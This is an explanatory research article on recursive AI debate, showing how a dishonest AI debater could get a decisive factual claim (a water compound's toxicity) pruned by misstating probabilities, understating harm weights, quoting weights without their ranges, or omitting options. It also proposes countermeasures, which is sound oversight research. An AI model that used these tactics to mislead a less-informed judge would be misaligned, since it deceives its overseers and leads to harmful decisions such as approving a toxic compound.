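# Gaming value-of-information pruning in AI debate: how a decisive factual claim can be made to look irrelevant

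## Recursive debate and the case for dropping subclaims

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than either, and the judge decides which one has won. The contest is meant to reward honesty, because each system gains by exposing the other's false statements. In recursive debate, the debaters break the main claim into subclaims (smaller claims that support it), pick one, and debate it as if it were the whole question. They repeat this step, called recursion, until they reach something the judge can settle directly.

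Each step of a debate takes time and money, and a debate about a practical decision raises far more subclaims than anyone could examine. Decision analysts choose what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before making a decision would improve that decision on average. A debate could use the same measure to drop subclaims that hardly matter. But someone has to supply the numbers for the calculation, and the debaters are the best informed, though one of them may be lying.

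### How a debate narrows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game, which is zero-sum. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither is forced to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the empirical assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

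Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate is now about passport processing, and the debaters have not compared the two places in other ways, such as their beaches. The researchers intend debates to narrow like this. The full reason for an answer is the tree of all relevant points and counterpoints, which is too large to show to a person. But if both debaters play as well as they can, the single path they take through the tree is evidence about all of it, since a debater with a better reply on another branch would have used it.

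A counting problem shows why one path can be enough. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, because they add up to the total. Bob names the false half, Alice splits that half again, and so on. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty halvings bring the dispute down to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues extend the argument to PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in long board games. Given optimal debaters, a judge limited to quick computations could answer any of them correctly.

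They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a label and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar could not falsify pixels and could only choose which true ones to show, but it still won about one game in nine. It won about one in four when it did not have to commit to a label beforehand. Choosing which facts the judge sees therefore helps a liar even when all of those facts are true.

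*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursive debate in which the debaters zoom in on sub-problems and argue about a single branch, and human judges rule only on the last sub-problem.

### More subclaims than anyone can examine

Any recursive debate needs an aggregator, the agreed rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. The prime-counting debate works because of its aggregator, which is addition. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give another simple aggregator, in which the main claim is true if every subclaim is true. Under that rule, any flaw a debater finds is decisive.

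Refuting one claim seldom settles a policy question. A city deciding whether to treat its water with a new compound has to weigh health, price, taste, the supplier's record and probably a few legal matters. If one debater shows that the other was wrong about taste, the right decision may not change. Irving and colleagues describe a method in which a debater summarises the evidence and the opponent can challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something like addition, but may not yield the right outcome in general. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

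Checking every claim in a recursive debate is infeasible. Li and colleagues point out that if each claim splits into *q* subclaims and the debate runs *d* levels deep, checking the full tree takes on the order of *q* to the power *d* steps. Ten subclaims per claim and four levels give 10,000 claims at the bottom. Debates written by people are smaller but still unwieldy. *GraphNLI* (2022) uses a dataset of 1,560 discussions from Kialo, a public debating website, with an average of 204 arguments per discussion and a median of 68. AI debaters could produce many more arguments.

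The evidence is mixed on whether only a handful of these subclaims matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the same event several times, then collected the questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Nine forecasts of a single college basketball game yielded a median of 28 distinct questions, and the count was still rising. For a set of events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the count seemed to level off at about five. The number of consequential subclaims therefore depends heavily on the question, and it can be large even for something as contained as a basketball game.

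Subclaims also differ widely in how much they matter. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then asked eight superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how the answers would change their estimates. The average question that came from the interviews and would resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The panel was small, but if the gap is anywhere near that size, most of the effort in a debate with carelessly chosen subclaims will go to questions that barely change the answer.

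### Value of information and the pruning rule

The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the value of information its modern form in 1966. It is the expected value of deciding after learning a fact, minus the expected value of deciding now. Write *X* for the fact, *a* for an option, and *U(a)* for how good the outcome is if one chooses *a*. Then:

VOI(*X*) = E over *X* of [ max over *a* of E( *U(a)* | *X* ) ] − max over *a* of E( *U(a)* )

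The last term is the average outcome of the default decision, which is the option with the best average outcome on present knowledge. To calculate the first term, we find the best option for each way *X* could turn out and note its average outcome in that case. We then average these outcomes, weighting each by the probability that *X* turns out that way. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) gives the same formula for choices between medical treatments, where *U(a)* is the money value of a treatment's health benefit minus its cost.

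The result is never negative, because a decision-maker who learns *X* can always ignore it and stick with the default. It is zero when the default remains a best choice however *X* turns out, so only facts that could change the decision have positive value. A factual subclaim is a factual crux if its truth or falsity would change which decision is best. A subclaim can be highly uncertain and strongly disputed and still have zero value by this measure. Heath and colleagues make the related point that agonising over a medical decision has little value if choosing wrongly would have minor consequences, even when the chance of being wrong is high.

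Pruning a subclaim means dropping it from the debate without examining it. The rule is to prune any subclaim whose value of information is below the checking cost, which is the resources used by one more step of recursion, measured in the same units as the outcomes.

Health economists already use this principle to decide when to stop research. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, an economic evaluation of a phone app in Sweden, treats the expected value of removing all uncertainty as the upper limit on what further research may cost. If research would cost more than that, it is better to adopt or reject the app on the existing evidence.

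### The running example: a city and a water treatment

Suppose a city is deciding whether to approve a new compound for treating its drinking water. Approval is worth +10 if the compound is safe and −90 if it is toxic, while rejection is worth 0 either way. An honest debater would report a 0.2 probability that the compound is toxic. One more step of recursion would settle whether it is, but would reduce the payoff by 2.

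| | Compound safe (probability 0.8) | Compound toxic (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | +10 | −90 | −10 |
| Reject now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then choose | +10 (approve) | 0 (reject) | +8 |

Approving now has an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Rejecting has an average payoff of 0, so the default decision is rejection. If the city first learns for certain whether the compound is toxic, it approves in the safe case and rejects in the toxic case, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The value of information is therefore 8 − 0 = 8. This is four times the checking cost, so the rule keeps the subclaim in the debate, and the city gains 6 on average after paying for the check.

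The value of 8 comes from the four times in five that the treatment is good and the city would otherwise reject it. The check does not prevent any poisoning, because the city already rejects the treatment by default. If the probability of toxicity were below 0.1, the city would approve by default instead. At 0.1 the two options tie, because approval averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. This probability is the decision threshold, where the best decision switches from one option to the other.

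Real checks make mistakes, particularly when the final decision is made by a judge who knows less than the debaters. Suppose the check is right nine times in ten, whether the compound is safe or toxic. The city approves when the result is "safe", so it now approves a few toxic compounds, and the average falls to 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 5.4, which is still well above 2. The rest of the analysis assumes a perfect check, which keeps the arithmetic simple and gives an upper bound on the value of any check of the same subclaim.

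Suppose the debaters also disagree about the supplier's price, and the higher figure would lower the value of approval by 2 points. On present knowledge the city should reject the compound at either price, and if it knew the compound was safe, it should approve at either price. The price is therefore not a crux, its value of information is zero, and pruning it saves 2 points at no loss. If toxicity is the only uncertainty that could change the decision, then perfect knowledge of everything is worth 8 points, the same as four checks use up. A debate that spends four steps on price, taste and the supplier's history before reaching toxicity on the fifth uses up 10 points to gain 8, so the city would have done better to reject the compound without a debate.

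The pruning rule measures value of information by how much the decision improves, but some recent work uses the same term for a different quantity. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores questions proposed by language models by how far the answers shift a prediction market's beliefs about a larger question. It defines value of information as the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. On that scale, settling whether the compound is toxic is worth about 0.72 bits, however much toxicity would harm the city. The decision measure depends on the stakes. If approving a toxic compound lost the city 1 point instead of 90, approval would average 7.8, a check would raise that to 8, and the value of information would be 0.2. The pruning rule would then rightly drop the subclaim, even though its value in bits would be unchanged.

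Regulators face a version of the city's problem. The US inventory of chemicals in commerce lists more than 86,000 substances, and toxicologists have studied only a small fraction of them in detail. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for deciding which toxicity tests are worth running. It also describes an earlier analysis that compared lifetime rodent tests with no testing and found that, for most chemicals, the tests were not worth their cost. Declining to check whether something is toxic can thus be the right decision, which is partly why a dishonest argument for declining is hard to spot. Leaving out delay, however, understates the burden of checking. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, an assessment based on a five-day animal study beat one based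 on a two-year rodent study in most scenarios, even though the agency presumed the faster method to be less certain.

### Where the numbers come from

In the city's case the numbers were simply given. In a debate somebody has to state them, and Hagiwara and colleagues pass on a warning from earlier work that the values an analyst places on health outcomes can strongly influence the result. The formula leaves a debater at least five things to supply:

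- The prior, which is the probability given to a claim before anyone examines it. In the example this is the 0.2, and it enters both terms of the formula.
- The value weights, the numbers that say how much one outcome counts against another, here +10 and −90.
- The list of options. The formula takes the best option on the list, so an option that nobody mentions (a small trial in one district, say) cannot win.
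- The stated ranges, meaning the lowest and highest values that each input is said to be able to take. These limit how far a fact could move the decision.
- The division into subclaims. Whether toxicity appears as one subclaim or as a dozen narrow ones about particular organs and doses determines what *X* is in the first place.

It would be safer for the judge to fill these in, but debate is used because the judge knows less than the debaters. Existing proposals already ask debaters for probabilities. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state confidence levels, and in the newer protocol that Buhl and colleagues describe, one debater's only job is to assign probabilities to the other's subclaims. Value weights are harder to set. The safety argument in Buhl and colleagues covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes anything that involves a value judgement.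 A city council can't exclude value judgements, since a large part of what it has to decide is how many points to deduct for a poisoned water supply.

Even honest debaters would get some of these inputs wrong. Reber and colleagues also asked models to predict which questions their forecasts would depend on. The models' lists matched the questions that actually divided the forecasts less well than randomly shuffled labels would have. A dishonest debater can use a value-of-information measure to choose what to hide from the judge. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis (2021)* proposes using such a measure to find which arguments support a conclusion, and notes that the same measure could identify the best arguments to attack to overturn that conclusion. Under a pruning rule, the dishonest debater may not need to attack an argument at all, because a low enough estimate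 of its value keeps it from reaching the judge.

Can a debater who controls some of these inputs get a decisive factual claim pruned, and if so, how large a misstatement does it take? Should the debaters, the judge, or a rule fixed in advance determine which subclaims the debate examines?

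## Misstating the probability of the decisive fact

The prior is the easiest input for a debater to falsify, because it is a single number and there is often no record to check it against. When a fact has only two possible answers, as toxicity does in the city's decision, a short calculation shows how the value of information depends on the prior and how far a debater must misstate the prior to get the fact dropped.

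### How the value changes with the probability

Let *p* be the probability that the compound is toxic, *G* the gain from approving a safe compound and *L* the loss from approving a toxic one. Rejecting the compound is worth 0, and approving it is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Approval is better when *p* is below the decision threshold, *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 0.1.

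In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) calculate the value of learning a fact by multiplying the probability that it will change the best option by the average payoff the decision-maker would otherwise have missed. Below the threshold, the city approves by default, so only learning that the compound is toxic changes its decision. This happens with probability *p* and saves *L*, so the check is worth *pL*. Above the threshold, the city rejects by default, so only learning that the compound is safe changes its decision, and the check is worth (1 − *p*)*G*.

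The value therefore rises linearly from zero, peaks at the threshold, and falls linearly back to zero when toxicity is certain. At the peak it equals *GL*/(*G* + *L*), which is 9 in the example.

| Probability of toxicity | Default decision | Value of information | Pruned at a checking cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Approve | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.02 | Approve | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.05 | Approve | 4.5 | No |
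| 0.10 | Tie | 9 | No |
| 0.20 | Reject | 8 | No |
| 0.50 | Reject | 5 | No |
| 0.85 | Reject | 1.5 | Yes |

If a check costs *c*, the rule prunes the crux when *p* is below *c*/*L* or above 1 − *c*/*G*. Here those cutoffs are about 0.022 and 0.8. Lowering *c* moves the cutoffs closer to 0 and 1, so a liar has to state a more extreme probability. When *c* is 1, for instance, they are about 0.011 and 0.9. When *c* is more than 9, the rule prunes the crux whatever the value of *p*.

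The curve is nine times as steep on the left as on the right, so the value of a check is hard to judge by eye. A probability of 0.02 is slightly closer to the threshold than 0.2 is, yet the check is worth 1.8 at 0.02 and 8 at 0.2. Felli and Hazen criticise measures based only on the distance from a threshold, because these leave out how much a changed decision is worth. When they reanalysed a published decision about treating a throat cancer, the input with the highest information value was one that the original analysts had not identified as important.

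### Understating the risk to win approval

Suppose a debater who wants approval states the probability as 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the judge accepts it. The value of information falls from 8 to 1.8, which is less than the checking cost, so the rule drops the one subclaim that could have changed the decision. A smaller lie would have failed, since stating 0.1 would have raised the value to 9 and stating 0.05 would have lowered it only to 4.5.

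If the judge also uses the false probability to reach a verdict, the default decision switches from rejection to approval, because at 0.02 approval appears to average 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8. The misstatement then removes the check and also selects the option that the check might have ruled out. Approval really averages −10, while a city that checks first averages 8 before the cost of the check. The harm is therefore 18, or 16 after subtracting the check's cost of 2.

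The harm is much smaller if the judge ignores the debater's number at the verdict and uses an independent estimate of 0.2. The city still loses the check, but it rejects the compound and gets 0. The harm is then 8, the value of the lost check.

The gap between the two cases widens as the true probability of toxicity rises. For any true probability *p* above the threshold, the harm is *pL* if the false number decides both the pruning and the verdict, and (1 − *p*)*G* if an accurate number decides the verdict. At a true probability of 0.5, the harms are 45 and 5. A debate may therefore use a debater's prior to decide whether a check is worthwhile, but if it skips the check, it should not treat that prior as a finding about toxicity.

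Separation also removes the motive for this lie. If the debater shares the honest estimate of 0.2, a check gives it an 80% chance of winning approval. If the rule prunes the check and the judge falls back on 0.2, the debater has no chance, so the check is in its interest.

This protection depends on the judge having a reasonably good estimate that did not come from the debater. If the judge independently believes the probability is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the judge will approve by default. A debater who gets the check dropped therefore gets approval, and the harm is 18 again.

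### Overstating the risk to secure rejection

A debater who wants rejection can use the other end of the curve by stating a probability of 0.85. The check then appears to be worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the rule prunes it. The city rejects the compound, as it would have done by default given the honest probability. The harm is 8 before subtracting the cost of checking.

Separating the two uses of the prior doesn't help here, because the judge's own 0.2 also leads to rejection. The debater also still has a motive to lie, since it has only a one in five chance of getting the rejection it wants if the claim is checked, and is certain to get it otherwise. The rejection looks like ordinary caution, and the city may never find out that it turned down a good treatment.

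This lie has to be large. Moving the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of toxicity by 16, and moving it from 0.2 down to 0.022 divides them by about 11. A smaller lie is enough when the honest estimate is already close to a cutoff. At an honest 0.7, the check is worth 3 points, and the debater only has to push the estimate past 0.8. But pruning the check then loses the city only 1 point net, because the check was barely worth running. Small misstatements therefore do little damage in this example, as long as they affect only the pruning.

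### When the catastrophe is rare

A judge may notice if a debater says 1 in 50 when the evidence points to 1 in 5, since most people could question that claim. A judge is less likely to notice a misstated probability when the danger is very unlikely and very large.

Suppose approving a toxic compound would lose the city 100,000 points instead of 90, and the true probability of toxicity is 1 in 5,000. Approving a safe compound still gains 10 points, so without a check, the city does better to reject if the probability of toxicity is above about 1 in 10,000. At the true probability, it rejects by default, and the check is worth 0.9998 × 10, or about 10 points. If a debater states the probability as 1 in 100,000, the check appears to be worth 100,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1 point. The rule then prunes the crux, and the default switches to approval, which appears to gain about 9 points on average but actually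 loses about 10. Before subtracting the cost of checking, the harm from skipping the check is about 20 points if the false probability also decides the verdict, and about 10 if the judge decides using their own accurate probability.

The honest estimate is 0.02% and the false one is 0.001%. The debater had to move the estimate by 18 percentage points in the first example, but here a move of about 0.02 points has the same effect.

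A record of past cases will rarely expose the lie. The rule prunes this crux only if the probability is below 1 in 50,000. To show that with 95% confidence from past cases alone, a debater would need about 150,000 comparable cases without a disaster, far more than the roughly 86,000 chemicals in the US inventory. An honest debater could not produce such a record either, so both sides would have to argue from something else, such as how the compound breaks down in the body. The judge can at least insist on hearing that argument before accepting a number this small.

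### How well people judge small probabilities

People in the same organisation can disagree enormously about a small risk. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of such a record, so it was poor evidence against the managers.

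Feynman made the low figure easier to assess by restating it as a claim that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Experiments support giving people this kind of help. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people who were told the probability of a serious accident at a chemical facility could judge the relative safety of different plants. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do so. In the city's case, a judge could ask how many of the 86,000 chemicals would be equally dangerous if the stated probability applied to all of them. At 1 in 5,000 the answer is about 17, and at 1 in 100,000 it is fewer than one. A toxicologist may well have a view on which number is closer to the truth.

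Context can also distort an estimate. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute described an example in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, they found that several people had been picking the lowest number on it. A debater who chose the comparison risks could probably change a judge's estimate substantially without saying anything false.

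Comparison with a known risk sometimes helps people estimate very small probabilities. In the same interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she said 1 in 70,000, which is close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and Karger said that researchers did not yet know whether the method improves forecasts on average. They have little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts this small, because the events happen too rarely to show whose forecast was right.

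Argument does not reliably bring people to agree on such numbers either. In 2022, Karger's institute ran a months-long forecasting tournament that paid participants for persuasive reasoning. AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the two groups still differed by a factor of about eight.

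Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, add that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. This helps a debater that wants a catastrophe ignored, because it can avoid mentioning the catastrophe. An honest warning, meanwhile, may sound more alarming than the evidence justifies. The researchers did not yet know whether skilled forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%.

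They mention that some advocates of the precautionary principle favour a cautious response, which is to act on the larger of two tiny probabilities when nobody can tell them apart. For pruning, this would amount to a floor under the stated prior. A floor of 1 in 5,000 would defeat the lie about the compound, since the check would still appear to be worth about 10 points. But it would also force a check on any alleged disaster with a loss above 10,000 points, however far-fetched, so a debater could waste the city's money by inventing disasters. The floor should apply only to pruning, because if it also applied to the verdict, anyone could block a proposal by alleging a disaster with a loss of more than about 50,000 points.

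### How well language models judge them

The judge in an AI debate could itself be a language model, and the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But a high score on ForecastBench, a public set of questions about real events, is weak evidence that a model can judge 1 in 5,000 risks, because of how forecasts are scored. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Forecasting 0.02 when the true probability is 0.2 worsens the expected score by 0.032, a large amount. Forecasting 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is 1 in 5,000 worsens it by about 0.00000004, which is too small to show on a leaderboard.

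Calibration tests, which compare stated probabilities with how often events occur, are also too coarse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grouped forecasts for 1,367 resolved events into bins. OpenAI's o3 did much better than the weakest model in the lowest bin, which covers 0 to 0.1. Yet if all 1,367 events had been 1 in 5,000 risks, most likely none would have happened, and the same is true at 1 in 100,000. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) similarly found models fairly well calibrated on events with less than a 10% chance.

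*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models avoid extreme probabilities. Its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the underlying models hedged towards 0.5. In one case, o3 had to estimate whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the next month. It calculated that such a record falls in about 0.13% of weeks, or roughly 0.6% over a month. It then answered 97%, leaving a 3% chance that the record would fall, and explained that it had subtracted a point for unknowns. Some allowance was fair because the Paris Olympics fell within that month, but part of the reduction was hedging.

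A judge that padded its estimates this way would be hard to trick into pruning the check on a catastrophe. If it turned 1 in 5,000 into 3%, the check would appear to be worth 9.7 and the rule would keep it. But the judge would also keep checks on dangers that really are negligible, at 2 points each. If it used the padded number for its verdict, it would reject nearly everything that carried a remote risk of disaster.

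Models do not always err in this direction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found them typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But when asked to write the forecast as a story, two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A debater who can influence how the judge receives a question may therefore be able to influence the judge's estimate.

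Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging, and that a statistical correction worked better. The correction pushes every forecast away from 0.5, so low probabilities become even lower. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed version, which multiplies the log odds by the square root of 3, on a different set of forecasts. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154, and the forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent with each other.

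For rare catastrophes, this correction could be dangerous even if every debater were honest. It would turn a forecast of 1 in 5,000 into roughly 1 in 2.5 million, so the check on the compound would appear to be worth 0.04 points instead of 10. With a possible loss of 100,000 points, the rule would prune any danger whose probability the judge had originally put below about 1 in 500.

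## Misstating value weights and leaving out options

A debater can report the honest probability of toxicity, 0.2, and still get the check dropped by understating how bad a poisoned water supply would be. Suppose it puts the loss from approving a toxic compound at 9 points instead of 90. Approval then appears to average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 6.2, so it becomes the default decision. A city that checked first would average 8. The check appears to be worth only 1.8, less than its cost of 2, so the rule prunes it.

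A false prior of 0.02 gave the same figure, because 0.02 × 90 equals 0.2 × 9. The harm before subtracting the cost of the check is also the same. It is 18 points if the judge also uses the false weight to decide the verdict, and 8 points if the judge goes back to a weight of 90.

### How large the lie has to be

With two options, the value of the check is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*. At the honest probability and gain, this value is 8 for any loss above 40, so a debater could halve the stated loss from 90 to 45 without changing it. Below 40, the value falls steadily, and it equals the checking cost when the stated loss is 10. A debater who wants approval must therefore understate the loss about ninefold.

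A debater who wants rejection gains nothing by exaggerating the loss, because the value stays at 8. It has to understate the gain from approving a safe compound. Stating the gain as 2.4 instead of 10, about a fourfold understatement, is enough because it lowers the value to 1.92.

A debater can also make a check look less valuable by shrinking the gain and the loss in proportion. The checking cost is in the same units as the outcomes, so someone has to decide how many points an hour of debate is worth. If the debater divides both outcomes by five, to +2 and −18, the decision threshold stays at 0.1 and the city still rejects by default, but the check now appears to be worth only 1.6. A judge who compared the outcomes only with each other would find nothing wrong.

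### Why evidence about the compound cannot expose a false weight

A misstated value weight is even harder to catch than a false prior, because outcomes can't disprove it. If the city approves the compound and people fall ill, their illness shows that the compound was toxic, but not whether the harm should count as 9 points or 90. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that judgments about weights express preferences and are not estimates of something verifiable. Researchers therefore usually look for bias in weights by looking for inconsistency, which would not catch a debater who says 9 throughout the debate.

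Part of a weight is factual, however. Suppose the 90 points stand for 1,000 people falling ill, at 0.09 points each. If a debater says that only 100 people would fall ill, the opponent can answer with medical evidence. Such evidence is irrelevant if the debater accepts the 1,000 but counts each illness as 0.009 points. The opponent can still object that the city's residents would never accept such a low figure. That is also a factual claim, but it is about the residents, and settling it means asking them or looking at their past choices. A debate that covers only the compound does not address that claim.

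The judge can make the lie easier to see by having the debaters state outcomes in ordinary units, such as people ill or dollars spent, before anyone converts them into points. The conversion rate is then a separate number that residents can recognise and reject.

### Why a weight needs a range

Even a weight that the residents actually gave can mislead. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, explain why with the example of someone choosing a flat who finds a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as good as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. Decision analysts commonly score each attribute from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best, then multiply the scores by weights. If the $20 cut adds 10 points to the rent score and the shorter journey adds 50 to the distance score, rent needs five times the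 weight of distance. But if 15 and 5 miles are the worst and best distances available, the shorter journey adds 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight even though the person's preferences are the same.

"Rent matters five times as much as distance" therefore means nothing until someone says what amounts of rent and distance are being compared. In swing weighting, the analyst specifies both amounts by asking how much a change from the worst level to the best on one attribute matters, compared with a change from worst to best on another.

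The trade-off procedure that Keeney and Raiffa published in 1976 does not use the word "importance". As Sun and colleagues describe it, the decision-maker compares two imaginary options. One has the best level of a lesser attribute and the worst level of everything else. The other starts with the worst level of everything, and the decision-maker improves its most important attribute until the two options seem equally good. If this improvement is worth a fifth as much as going from the worst level to the best, the lesser attribute gets a fifth of the most important attribute's weight.

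A dishonest debater can mislead without saying anything false by quoting a value and leaving out the range it applies to. Suppose the council once put the loss from a contamination that would make 100 people ill at 9 points. The new compound could make 1,000 people ill, so if every illness counts equally, the loss is 90. The debater quotes the council's 9 accurately but doesn't mention that it was for 100 illnesses, so the check appears to be worth 1.8.

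### Whether people correct for the range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people would notice such a change. They asked students to weight six attributes of five flats and six attributes of five possible sites for a natural gas plant. The students then did both tasks again after the range of one attribute had grown or shrunk. For example, the worst environmental damage from a gas plant went from $16 million to $12 million, or the reverse. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights from the 20 students who could follow the instructions, one was correct, and only about half moved in the right direction.

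The required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment. The researchers ran a simpler test with cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. They told 34 students that fuel economy counted twice as much as weight, then doubled every car's miles per gallon. Fuel economy should then have counted four times as much as weight. Twenty-four students said the ratio should stay the same, and five gave the correct answer. A second group, whose instructions strongly hinted that the ratio should change, did no better, though the wording seems to have confused them.

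Later experiments found that people adjusted their weights to attribute ranges, but too little. *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) compared two ways of obtaining weights and found under-adjustment with both, though the bias was smaller with a regression procedure than when people stated ratios directly. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collected such results on a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The results from von Nitzsch and Weber ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), people who simply rated importance scored 0.12, compared with 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

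*Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, by contrast, tested five measures of importance, including people's own ratings, and found that all five changed with the range.

These scores suggest that a judge would often recognize that the quoted loss of 9 is too low. A judge who made only 12% of the required correction would raise the loss to about 19. The check would then appear worth 3.7, and the rule would keep it. Almost any correction is enough in this example, because the check's honest value is four times the checking cost. The trick works on a judge who makes no correction, and most of the students in the car test made none.

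The evidence on final decisions is also mildly reassuring. In the first experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the students' wrong weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. But the researchers had altered the ranges only modestly, whereas a debater looking for a misleading precedent can pick one with a range ten times too small.

Monat shows how a badly matched range can distort a choice. A buyer gives price 70% of the weight when choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Scoring the cheapest 10 and the most expensive 0 gives a $200 difference the full 70% weight, so the cheapest car wins even though it is the worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat suggests asking the buyer beforehand which prices would be excellent and which terrible, regardless of the cars on offer. All 42 people who rated a similar set of cars this way ranked them sensibly,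 while six made an error with swing weights. Monat designed the test around the kind of case where swing weights do badly, so it does not show that fixed scales are better in general.

Fixed scales suit a debate because the council can set them before either debater speaks. If the council has already said that one illness counts as 0.09 points, a debater cannot present the loss from 100 illnesses as the loss from 1,000.

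The wording of the question also matters, but less. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops using two versions of the trade-off procedure. The average weight on the most important attribute was 0.592 in one version and 0.553 in the other. A debater who chose the version could shift the weights slightly, but by far less than the ninefold change needed here.

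### Leaving out an option

A debater can also hide a crux by leaving out an option, even if every number they state is honest. Suppose the true probability of toxicity is 0.02. If the only options listed are approval and rejection, the check is worth 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, and the rule correctly prunes it. Suppose also that an earlier trial left some of the compound in one reservoir. The city could reject the compound and clean up the reservoir, which would be worth 20 points if the compound is toxic and would waste 5 if it is safe.

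| Option | Compound safe (probability 0.98) | Compound toxic (probability 0.02) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −90 | 8 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject and clean up | −5 | +20 | −4.5 |

Approval is still the default, but a city that checks first can now approve in the safe case and clean up in the toxic one, for an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 10.2. The check is worth 2.2, which is more than it costs. The clean-up option makes toxicity worth checking, but a debater can easily justify leaving it out because it looks like the worst option on the list.

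In this example, the omission leaves the city only 0.2 points worse off after subtracting the price of the check. The harm grows with the value of the missing option. If the clean-up were worth 200 points in the toxic case, the check would be worth 5.8 points, and omitting that option would leave the city 3.8 points worse off.

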